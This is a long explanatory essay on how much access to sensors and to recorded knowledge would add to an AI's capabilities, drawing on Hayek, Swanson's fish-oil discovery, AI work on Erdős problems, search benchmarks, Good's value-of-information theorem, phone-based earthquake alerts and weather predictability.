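The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles users of a connected product to the data that their use generates. They can also tell the manufacturer to send it to another company, so a farmer can have a tractor's data sent to an independent repair shop. An AI company could collect data from many devices this way, but each user would have to request the transfer. Large platforms that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet and Amazon, cannot receive data this way, though they are among the companies best placed to combine it.

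Under the EU's data protection rules, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an unrelated one. A hospital that holds scans to treat patients, for example, can't simply connect its archive to a general-purpose AI. This limit doesn't apply to anonymous data, but street footage that shows recognisable faces is personal data.

National security rules also limit access to vehicle data. In 2021, China issued rules that require carmakers to keep "important" data in the country unless an export passes a government security assessment. Important data includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. In January 2025, the United States adopted a ban on the import and sale of connected cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software and hardware. The ban phases in by model year, starting with software in 2027 models. Each government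 fears what the other could learn from cameras on cars, so one AI is unlikely to receive data from both countries' fleets with both governments' approval.

Public reaction can matter as much as law. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, has a feature called Search Party. When someone reports a lost dog in Ring's app, AI software searches recordings from nearby outdoor cameras, and the owner of a camera with a match decides whether to share the clip. Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026. Many viewers saw a surveillance network that could look for people just as easily, and within days Ring called off a planned partnership with Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras many American police forces use. Connecting the cameras was comparatively easy because a single company ran the service they all used, but Ring still faced opposition from owners who did not want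 their doorbells to become part of a search system.

### Hayek's objection

In a 1945 essay against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central board could have enough information to run an economy efficiently. He was replying to planners such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a board with enough information could do so. Much of the information is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry will make its return trip half empty or who has spare stock during a shortage. This knowledge changes quickly, and some of it consists of skills and hunches that people can't put into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions.

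Some people who have local knowledge could share it but don't want to. A haulier who knows that a lorry is empty can make money from that knowledge, but will make less once everybody else knows. Sensors don't solve this problem, because the haulier can leave the lorry's tracker switched off or sell its data only to friends.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case. It can turn local knowledge into shareable data by digitising old records, learning experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and finding patterns that no human could list. It also lets a central office process far more data. In their example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn such things from checkout data.

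Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, each with one asset, such as a shop. While local knowledge can't move, the managers should own the shops. A café manager who owns the ovens can still profit from knowing the neighbourhood's tastes after a quarrel with the franchise, so she has more reason to learn them. Once the knowledge can move, and if the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

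$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar{K}}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates the shops. $\bar{K}$ is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a manager's extra output that she could achieve without headquarters.

In a chain of 100 shops with $\alpha$ at 0.2, coordination has to make effort about six times as productive to meet the condition if headquarters can process only 20 of the shops. If headquarters can process all 100, a gain of just over 20 per cent is enough. Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

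This is a good answer to the part of Hayek's argument about people who can't pass on what they know, but a weaker one when people refuse to. Walmart can read its tills because it owns them. For an AI to read every shop's tills the same way, one owner would have to buy all the shops, and competition authorities would object long before that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list competition law, privacy law and data localisation among the forces that could preserve decentralisation. They add that people still do better with rare cases and signals they can read on the spot, and that a local decision-maker can react faster than a distant one when milliseconds count. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

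Central control may also leave less local knowledge to collect. The café manager who no longer owns the ovens has less reason to study her customers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* finds a related effect in a theoretical model of learning. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to the knowledge everyone shares. When AI agents give them advice that fits their own situation, they put in less effort, and the shared knowledge can shrink. An AI that relied on human observations could therefore end up with fewer of them, though we can't tell from a theoretical model how large the effect would be, and better sensors might replace some of what people stopped noticing.

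Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use "transformative AI" to mean systems that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They start from an AI that is already capable, so their argument is no reason to think that access made it so.

### Why owners might join up anyway

The strongest reason to expect much wider access is that companies profit from connecting their systems. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it was sharing live sales data with its suppliers, which gained from knowing what to deliver. Mrs. Fields, a chain of biscuit shops, used a central computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Both companies connected their shops decades before today's AI. Carmakers now include basic connected services free for long periods, partly to collect data for developing later models.

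Owners may connect a device because the service is convenient, as millions did with doorbells, or because an insurer or a large customer requires it. A company that supplies software to thousands of hospitals or factories could gain access to all of them through ordinary contracts.

States have further reasons to connect devices, such as policing and defence, and powers that companies lack. Security World Market reports that China still has the most installed surveillance cameras, though its market for new ones shrank in 2025 for the fourth year running. If China still has around half of the world's cameras, a determined government there could try to connect hundreds of millions of them to one system. It would have to deal with old analogue equipment and with many separate agencies and shopkeepers, but it could order those owners to cooperate.

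A defender of the access argument can therefore drop the claim that an AI would have every sensor and still argue that one run by a large state or company could plausibly draw on more sensors than any person or institution has used before. Rivals would have similar systems, and each would lack access to much of the others' data.

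## What access to all recorded knowledge adds

An AI can get written records much more easily than live feeds. Companies have already trained models on much of the public web, and many models can also search it. Private archives and hospital records stay closed for the same reasons as doorbell cameras, but today's models have still read far more than any person could. If reading makes an AI more intelligent, the effect should already be measurable.

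### Remembering and looking up

A model can hold a fact in its weights or fetch it from a document while it works on an answer. It is more likely to retain a fact that thousands of training documents repeat, and may not retain one that appears in a single document. The model can immediately use what is in its weights, together with everything else it has learned. For example, it may name a disease when someone describes white, numb fingers without using any medical terms. But the weights don't keep a reliable record of where a fact came from, and they contain no information about events after training ended.

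The software looks up a fact by placing a document, with its exact wording and date, in the context window. This works well for train times, contract clauses and facts that few people have written about. The main limit is space. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a context window of a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If a mathematics paper is 15,000 tokens long, about 66 papers fit at once. The model has to select them, which is hard to do well without some idea of what to look for.

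*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests AI models on questions whose answers they learned in training and questions whose answers they did not. Without search, the models answered 98.5 to 99.5 per cent of the first group correctly, so they did not need to look anything up. They answered only 19 to 39 per cent of the second group correctly, largely because they often declined to answer. Search could help with these questions, but a model has to detect that it needs to search. A model from the company Mistral searched on only 20 per cent of them when search was available.

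Even a model that searches may not find the answer. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five models, each with its maker's own search tools, on 423 deliberately hard questions. None of the five has a recorded correct answer for 244 of the questions.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best argument for reading everything is that two published facts can together imply a discovery that nobody has made. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, called this "undiscovered public knowledge", as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains. Specialists mostly read their own field, so if two fields have no articles in common, each can hold half of an answer for decades without anyone combining the two.

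Swanson's first example, in 1986, was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers tighten until the fingers turn white and numb. *EpiphaNet* describes his search in roughly these steps:

1. He looked through the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red blood cells did not change shape easily.
2. He then searched the literature on these properties of blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. It showed that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
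3. He put the two together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Fish oil affects the blood, and the blood affects Raynaud's, but nobody had connected fish oil to Raynaud's. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a second link between the two, through the tendency of blood platelets to clump.

A clinical trial three years later partly supported the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came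 from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but it showed which patients the oil helped, which Swanson could not have read anywhere.

An AI could look for such links between all fields at once, including chains of four or five steps that no single reader is likely to complete. But it would find too many. Ten thousand medical topics make about 50 million pairs, and many of those have something in common, such as an effect on the blood. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of relationships they shared with it. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, ranked 166th on the migraine list. A more refined statistical measure ranked both even lower.

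Swanson may have had an easier task than the program. Accounts differ on whether he searched outwards from Raynaud's or started with both topics and compared the titles of their papers. A current language model would probably rank fish oil much higher than 1,025th, because it can judge whether a mechanism makes medical sense. But the program also had the relevant literature, so the improvement would come from the model's better judgement.

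### Erdős's problems

Mathematics offers cleaner evidence than medicine because proofs don't require trials on patients. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

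In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. Other people had already solved the problems, and GPT-5 had found their published papers, which Bloom had missed. Finding them was useful, and it is a good example of what access to the literature can do.

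On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem, but none contained the counterexample.

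It is hard to judge a model's ability from announcements like this one. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the cost and the human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore reports a controlled test. Bloom chose 68 open problems he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet connection but could use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a program could check every step.

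A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

These scores may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job in itself. When other people translated the 18-page May counterexample into Lean, the result was 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the original could cite.

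Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18, gives an idea of the level. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which manage it without going above 7. Erdős asked how small the largest number, $N$, can be in a set of $n$ numbers. He conjectured that there is some fixed fraction $c$, greater than zero, for which

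$$N \geq c \cdot 2^n$$

always holds. The best construction that anyone had published reached about 0.22 times $2^n$. Astra proved that no such fraction exists: however small a $c$ one picks, some set beats it. The proof cost $405 on one attempt and $1,384 on another, and two more attempts failed.

Astra can't have looked this solution up, because nobody had published one. It could still have found useful techniques in the papers or learned them in training. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. But all five models had the same library and budget, and only Astra solved anything, so the difference came from the model. Astra also solved problem 74 in all six attempts, using what appear to be three distinct arguments, which would be odd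 if it were reproducing a partly memorized text.

More solutions followed within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and many of the solutions were in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month.

### The same model with and without a library

The most direct way to measure what access adds is to test the same model with and without it. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, did this with open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, most of them more obscure than Bloom's 68 problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each tried 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 apiece, once with the library of 476,000 papers and once without it. The library did not improve their scores, but each tenfold increase in spending on the models' own work raised the share of conjectures solved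 by about ten percentage points.

This is good evidence that a lack of access to papers wasn't what held these models back, though it has limits. The models had probably learned from many of the same papers in training, so the experiment measured what a library adds to that training. With only 100 conjectures, random variation could also hide a gain of a few points. And in the larger collection from which the 100 came, almost half of the conjectures concern sequences whose catalogue entries cite no literature, so there may have been little to find.

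The result is very different for questions of fact. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), two small models did better on a French trivia quiz when given a search tool. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search raised the scores of three small models by an average of 25 percentage points on questions that required looking up an entry in the official list of dangerous cargo. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, gained almost 50 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less than 6, and its costs rose 538-fold.

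*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions across many fields. Its makers required that nobody could answer a question quickly by searching the internet, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), so it is a hard test of what search can add. The results summary *Humanity's Last Exam* gives scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with and without tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists both kinds of score for a Chinese model, as reported by its maker, DeepSeek.

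| Test | Model | Without | With | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% | Web search |
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% | Web search |
| Dangerous cargo list | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% | Web search |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | Tools, not specified |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search and running code |

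For at least Mythos Preview, search may account for only part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam in those runs, because running code may also have helped. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools, but without a matching score for the model alone, it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

Search can also make a model's estimates less accurate. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated quantities on subjects such as pay, health and personality. With web search, Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140 per cent and Gemini Pro's by 77 per cent. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setting, seemed to improve, but the change could have been due to chance. The experiment was small and preliminary. One explanation may be that a model with a good general impression of a subject sometimes gives too much weight to the few pages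 it finds.

### Patel's question

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised a huge part of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice links between symptoms and causes and come up with a cure, which is Swanson's method applied to the whole of medicine.

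Patel's premise no longer holds in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. Most of the mathematics that Astra could draw on was already in print in 2023, and the models of that year had presumably read a good deal of it. The biggest changes since then have been in how well models reason and how long they can work on one problem. This suggests, in answer to Patel, that having read everything was not enough without the ability to use it.

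Some of the 2026 results are more secure than others. A program has checked Astra's five solutions step by step, though mathematicians are still working out how new the ideas in them are. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. Others can check it by calculation, but how much he guided the model is not public. Many of the proofs in OpenAI's October release come with Lean versions. The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI had said the proofs without them could contain errors.

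The medical half of the question is still open. A proof only has to be correct, but a promising link between a substance and a disease still has to be tested in a trial like the one with fish oil. A model could already have suggested a dozen good treatments that no one has yet shown to work.

### What nobody wrote down

"All recorded knowledge" also leaves out a lot of what people know. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None got one to work from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one, and some of those people could not say exactly which detail mattered. Skill of this kind is called tacit knowledge. Film of experts at work captures some of it, but nobody has filmed most of it.

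Even in mathematics, papers leave out much of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Mathematicians usually publish the statement they settled on without the ones they tried and dropped, so readers see few examples of the harder skill.

Failures are missing from the literature on a larger scale. A chemist whose reaction doesn't work tends to try something else, and journals have little interest in publishing the failure. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to repeat Swanson's method by machine, because when no paper connects A to C, the literature doesn't show whether nobody has thought of the connection or several laboratories have tried it and got nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom are an exception, since they report 172 completed attempts on problems that Astra never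 solved.

Local facts of the kind Hayek described, such as which lorry is half empty today, mostly go unrecorded too, or are out of date by the time someone writes them down.

Recorded knowledge also contains errors. Bloom's website listed solved problems as open, and *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* reports that some of its own test questions may have a wrong or outdated answer in the key. An AI that has read everything can notice that two sources contradict each other even when no human has read both. But it may need a new measurement to find out which one is right. It can't settle the question by counting sources, because a thousand websites may have copied the same mistake.

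### More experience instead of more intelligence

In *Superhistory Redux*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2021) instead describes what an AI gains from all this reading in terms of time. He thinks of AI as a store of digested experience that grows by decades or centuries a week, and calls the result "superhistory" to distinguish it from superintelligence. People can draw on this experience too. Rao says that years of using Google have not made him smarter than his father, but in a sense they have made him older. He also describes the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who grew up playing against computers, as 200 years old in chess terms, though he admits that he made up the number.

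Rao's account fits the tests with search rather well. A model that lacks a fact does much better once it can look the fact up, just as a newcomer to a trade does better with an experienced colleague to ask. Rao also points out that experience can be repetitive, so someone with twenty years in a job may have had the same year twenty times. Much of the written record is repetitive too. For example, the ten-thousandth account of a football match adds very little to the first hundred.

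In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), a thread of posts, Rao goes further and says that clever people overestimate the importance of cleverness. He offers little evidence beyond the unremarkable lives of some people with record IQs. Swanson's discovery is a better example than any he gives, because few people had looked at both literatures and the inference that joined them was short. Problem 1 is harder to explain that way. Mathematicians with long careers and access to much the same papers had been working on it since 1931, but the disproof required an argument that none of them had found.

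## What more sensors add, and what they cannot predict

Papers and books mostly describe the past. Sensors add information about the present that a library can't provide, such as which pump is overheating or where the ground has begun to shake. But the access argument holds only if the millionth sensor is still worth having and a better view of the present leads to better decisions about the future.

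### Free information and the ideal reasoner

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that is the closest thing the access argument has to a theorem. Suppose someone has to choose between several actions and can either choose now or look at some free evidence first. Good showed that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. In symbols:

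$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid e]\right] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $U(a)$ is its payoff, $e$ is what the evidence shows, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The left side is the expected payoff when the reasoner sees the evidence and then picks the best action, averaged over everything the evidence might show. The right side is the expected payoff when it picks one action without seeing the evidence.

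In the proof, $a^*$ is the best action without looking. The reasoner can still choose $a^*$ after looking, so whatever the evidence shows, its best choice is at least as good as $a^*$. The expected payoff of $a^*$, averaged over everything the evidence might show, is the same as it was before looking. The left side therefore can't be smaller than the right, and it is larger if there is any chance that the evidence will lead to a better choice. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a blurred camera picture.

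The mathematician David Blackwell had already asked, in the early 1950s, when one source of information is better than another for every decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his answer as three equivalent conditions. Someone could produce the worse source's readings by adding random noise to the better source's. Any strategy that works with the worse source is also available with the better one. Every ideal reasoner, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, does at least as well with the better source. Good's theorem is a simple case in which the worse source gives no information.

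Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of sensors unranked. A microphone is better than a thermometer for some decisions and worse for others. But a reasoner that adds a thermometer to its microphone can always ignore the thermometer, so the pair is at least as good as the microphone alone. An ideal reasoner with every sensor on Earth would therefore do at least as well as the same reasoner with fewer. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which could be zero.

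Real reasoners also break its assumptions. They need computing power to process the data. They may misjudge what the evidence means, which may be why web search made Claude Sonnet's estimates worse in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that an agent who underreacts to evidence may fail to take advantage of better information.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee can also fail when other people respond to what the reasoner knows. Suppose two strangers agree on a price for a sealed box that neither has opened. If the seller then openly looks inside, the buyer may suspect that the contents are worth less than the price and back out, so the seller loses a sale by taking a free look. Wheeler describes the traditional reply, that such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. That reply preserves the theorem,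 but it also means that free information is rarer than it seems.

### What a sensor is worth to a repair manager

Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of failing this month. A failure costs 100, and a repair that is certain to prevent it costs 20. With no other information, the manager is better off waiting, because the expected loss from waiting is only 10.

Now the manager installs a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the machine is about to fail. It gives an alarm in 18 per cent of months, half of them false. After an alarm, the chance of failure is therefore 50 per cent, and the repair is worth its price. With no alarm, the chance is only about 1 per cent, and the manager waits. The expected cost is now the price of the repairs plus the loss from the failures that the sensor misses:

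$$0.18 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 100 = 4.6$$

With perfect information, the manager would repair the machine only in the 10 per cent of cases where it was about to fail, at an expected cost of 2. Perfect information about this machine is therefore worth 8, and the first sensor provides 5.4 of that.

| Information about the machine | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One sensor | 4.6 |
| Two sensors | 3.7 |
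| Three sensors | 2.7 |
| Perfect | 2 |

The rows for two and three sensors hold if each sensor is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Once the manager has three sensors, adding every other camera, microphone and database on Earth could save at most another 0.7.

Adding a sensor to the same machine can leave a limited reasoner worse off. If the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time, an alarm raises the estimated chance of failure to only 14 per cent, which is too low to justify a repair. An ideal manager would ignore the alarm and keep the expected cost at 10, but a manager who trusted every alarm would pay 12.4 on average.

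These limits apply to a single decision. A company with a thousand such machines would save an expected 5,400 a month by putting one sensor on each, but less than 8 by putting all thousand sensors on the same machine. A worldwide network is valuable mainly because it can supply the first sensor for an enormous number of decisions. This benefit of access is real, but the company could also get it with simple alarms and a rule to repair any machine whose alarm is ringing.

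### Shared faults

The table assumed unrelated mistakes, but sensors often go wrong together. Thermometers on sunny walls all read too high on the same afternoon, and averaging them doesn't remove the error they share. If $N$ sensors measure the same thing, the variance of their average, which is its typical squared error, is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sensor and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, ten sensors give 0.19 and a thousand give 0.101. No number of them can get below 0.1, which ten sensors with unrelated errors would reach.

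A different type of instrument helps more than another copy of the same one. A satellite that measures temperature from above doesn't share the error caused by sunny walls, so comparing its readings with those taken at the walls can reveal that error. An AI with access to many types of sensor would have an advantage if it noticed the disagreement and could tell which instrument was wrong.

### Earthquake warnings from phones

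Google has shown how much poor sensors can do in large numbers. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how the company detects earthquakes with the accelerometers in Android phones, the motion sensors used to flip the screen when the user turns the phone sideways. An earthquake produces a fast, fairly weak P-wave and a slower, more damaging S-wave. When a stationary phone detects what may be a P-wave, it sends a signal and its approximate location to a server. The server checks whether signals from many phones fit a single earthquake, estimates its position and magnitude, and alerts people the S-wave may not have reached yet.

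*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. It sent about 18 million alerts a month, for around 60 earthquakes, across 98 countries. In a user survey, 36 per cent of respondents had received the alert before the shaking, 28 per cent during it and 23 per cent afterwards. Respondents chose to answer, so the true shares may differ. According to Stogaitis, the number of people with access to any earthquake warning system rose from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, mostly because of the phones. Many of these people live in countries that can't afford a network of seismic instruments.

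*How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports that only three of about 1,300 alerts were false. Thunderstorms caused two of them by shaking many phones at once, which is the kind of shared fault included in the formula.

The system's worst failure was in Turkey in February 2023, when two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. The first had a magnitude of 7.8, but the system estimated it at between 4.5 and 4.9. It sent only 469 of the loud alerts that can wake a sleeping person, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake, and the system issued 10 million loud alerts. The phones had supplied enough data for a much better warning, but the original algorithm had failed to use it.

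The second run is weaker evidence than a live success, because the researchers already knew the right answer. The system later did well live, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Turkey in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake within 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million users, with a median warning of 56 seconds before weak shaking. But a magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 250 times as much energy, so this doesn't show that Google has solved the problem of very large earthquakes.

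In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), the seismologist Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system, explains that it can only detect an earthquake that has already begun, not predict one. Scientists can't forecast an earthquake's time, place and size days ahead, and he says they are not even sure that this is physically possible. More phones would make detection faster and more accurate, but they record shaking at the surface, while the timing of the next earthquake depends on rock kilometres below.

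### Weather forecasts from raw observations

Weather services forecast days ahead using one of the largest sensor networks in the world. Normally, a service first combines its observations with the previous forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, a step called data assimilation. A supercomputer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how the weather will develop from that estimated state.

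*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, a neural network that replaces the whole forecasting process. The first part turns readings from satellites, ships, balloons and weather stations into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The second predicts how that state will change, one day at a time, and the third produces local forecasts. The researchers trained the network on data from before 2018 and tested it on data from 2018. On a coarse global grid, it matched or beat the main American forecasting model for most variables and lead times, and came close to the more accurate European model for most variables. It used about 8 per cent of the observations available to conventional systems, and a full forecast took about a second on four graphics processors.

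To find out which observations mattered, Allen and colleagues removed them by type and retrained the first part each time. Without any satellite data, its estimate of the current atmosphere became much worse for every variable. The most important instruments were sounders on low-orbiting satellites, which measure temperature and humidity at different heights. Stations, ships and balloons mattered most for conditions at the surface. The experiment measured errors in the starting state but didn't test how much of the added error persisted in the forecast.

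Tests on other systems found smaller effects from smaller losses:

- In *HealDA* (2026), long gaps in data from microwave sounders raised the error of the starting state by around 5 to 10 per cent for most variables.
- In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), withholding 30 per cent of weather stations made almost no difference to forecasts, and withholding half made them only modestly worse over the next 18 hours.
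- In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), removing any satellite instrument generally raised the error, but for some instruments a few variables became more accurate. An ideal reasoner would never expect to gain by losing data, so the model had presumably made poor use of it.

A dense network can lose many weather stations without losing much information, because nearby stations report much the same weather. If a satellite instrument is the only one of its type, no other instrument provides similar data.

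Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, divided the uncertainty of Aardvark's forecasts by source. They added random variation separately to the part that reads the observations and the part that steps the weather forward, then measured how far the forecasts spread. The observations accounted for 13 per cent of the spread after one day and 4 per cent after ten days. When they withheld data from the most influential sounder, the share due to observations grew sharply, but the total spread changed by no more than 4 per cent.

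For this model, learning the physics better would probably reduce uncertainty more than adding another instrument. Almeida and colleagues stress that their figures are lower bounds, and in a control experiment the observations' share after one day was closer to a quarter. Their system also remains considerably behind the European weather centre's own set of forecasts, and they attribute part of that gap to missing observations. Aardvark receives no aircraft data, for instance.

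Adding data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which four AI weather models received perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast. In the real atmosphere these variables depend on each other, so correcting one should also improve the others. Two of the models spread the correction to the other variables sensibly, while the other two gained less from the same data.

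### Why weather forecasts run out

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that a small error in today's measurements grows into a large error in the forecast. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days. If a forecast starts with an error of $e_0$ and becomes useless when the error reaches $e_{max}$, it lasts for

$$t = 1.5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{e_{max}}{e_0}\right) \text{ days}$$

Making the measurements ten times as accurate adds about 3.3 doublings, or 5 days. Adding another 5 days requires another tenfold improvement. If the improvement comes only from averaging more sensors with unrelated errors, each tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many sensors, so adding 10 days takes ten thousand times as many.

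In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that no amount of money could extend the forecast for ever, even though this arithmetic allows it. The atmosphere contains structures of every size, from storm systems thousands of kilometres across down to gusts in a garden, and errors in small structures grow much faster than errors in large ones. An unobserved gust soon causes an error in the forecast for a cloud, and that error later spoils the forecast for a whole storm. Observing smaller structures delays this, but each further reduction in size adds less time than the one before.

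Some illustrative numbers make the limit visible. Say that errors take five days to spread to the largest structures from those half their size. In a standard theory of turbulence, the same step between structures half as large takes 0.63 times as long. The total time for an error to climb from the tiniest gust to the largest storm is then

$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

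Sensors that capture the first three steps add about ten days to a weather forecast. Sensors for everything smaller, down to every gust on Earth, add less than three and a half days. Lorenz's model gave a limit of a little over two weeks, and Allen and colleagues still put the theoretical limit at 15 days.

Work with AI models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, to make its forecasts match the weather that had followed. The error after ten days fell by an average of 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They concluded that forecasts well beyond two weeks are possible if the starting conditions are accurate enough.

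There are two reasons for doubt. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, so the adjustment had probably corrected many of GraphCast's own faults. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that very small errors in Pangu-Weather don't grow as fast as physics predicts. A model without that fast growth could make the weather look more predictable than it is. Two weeks is therefore still the safer estimate, but nobody has proved it for the real atmosphere.

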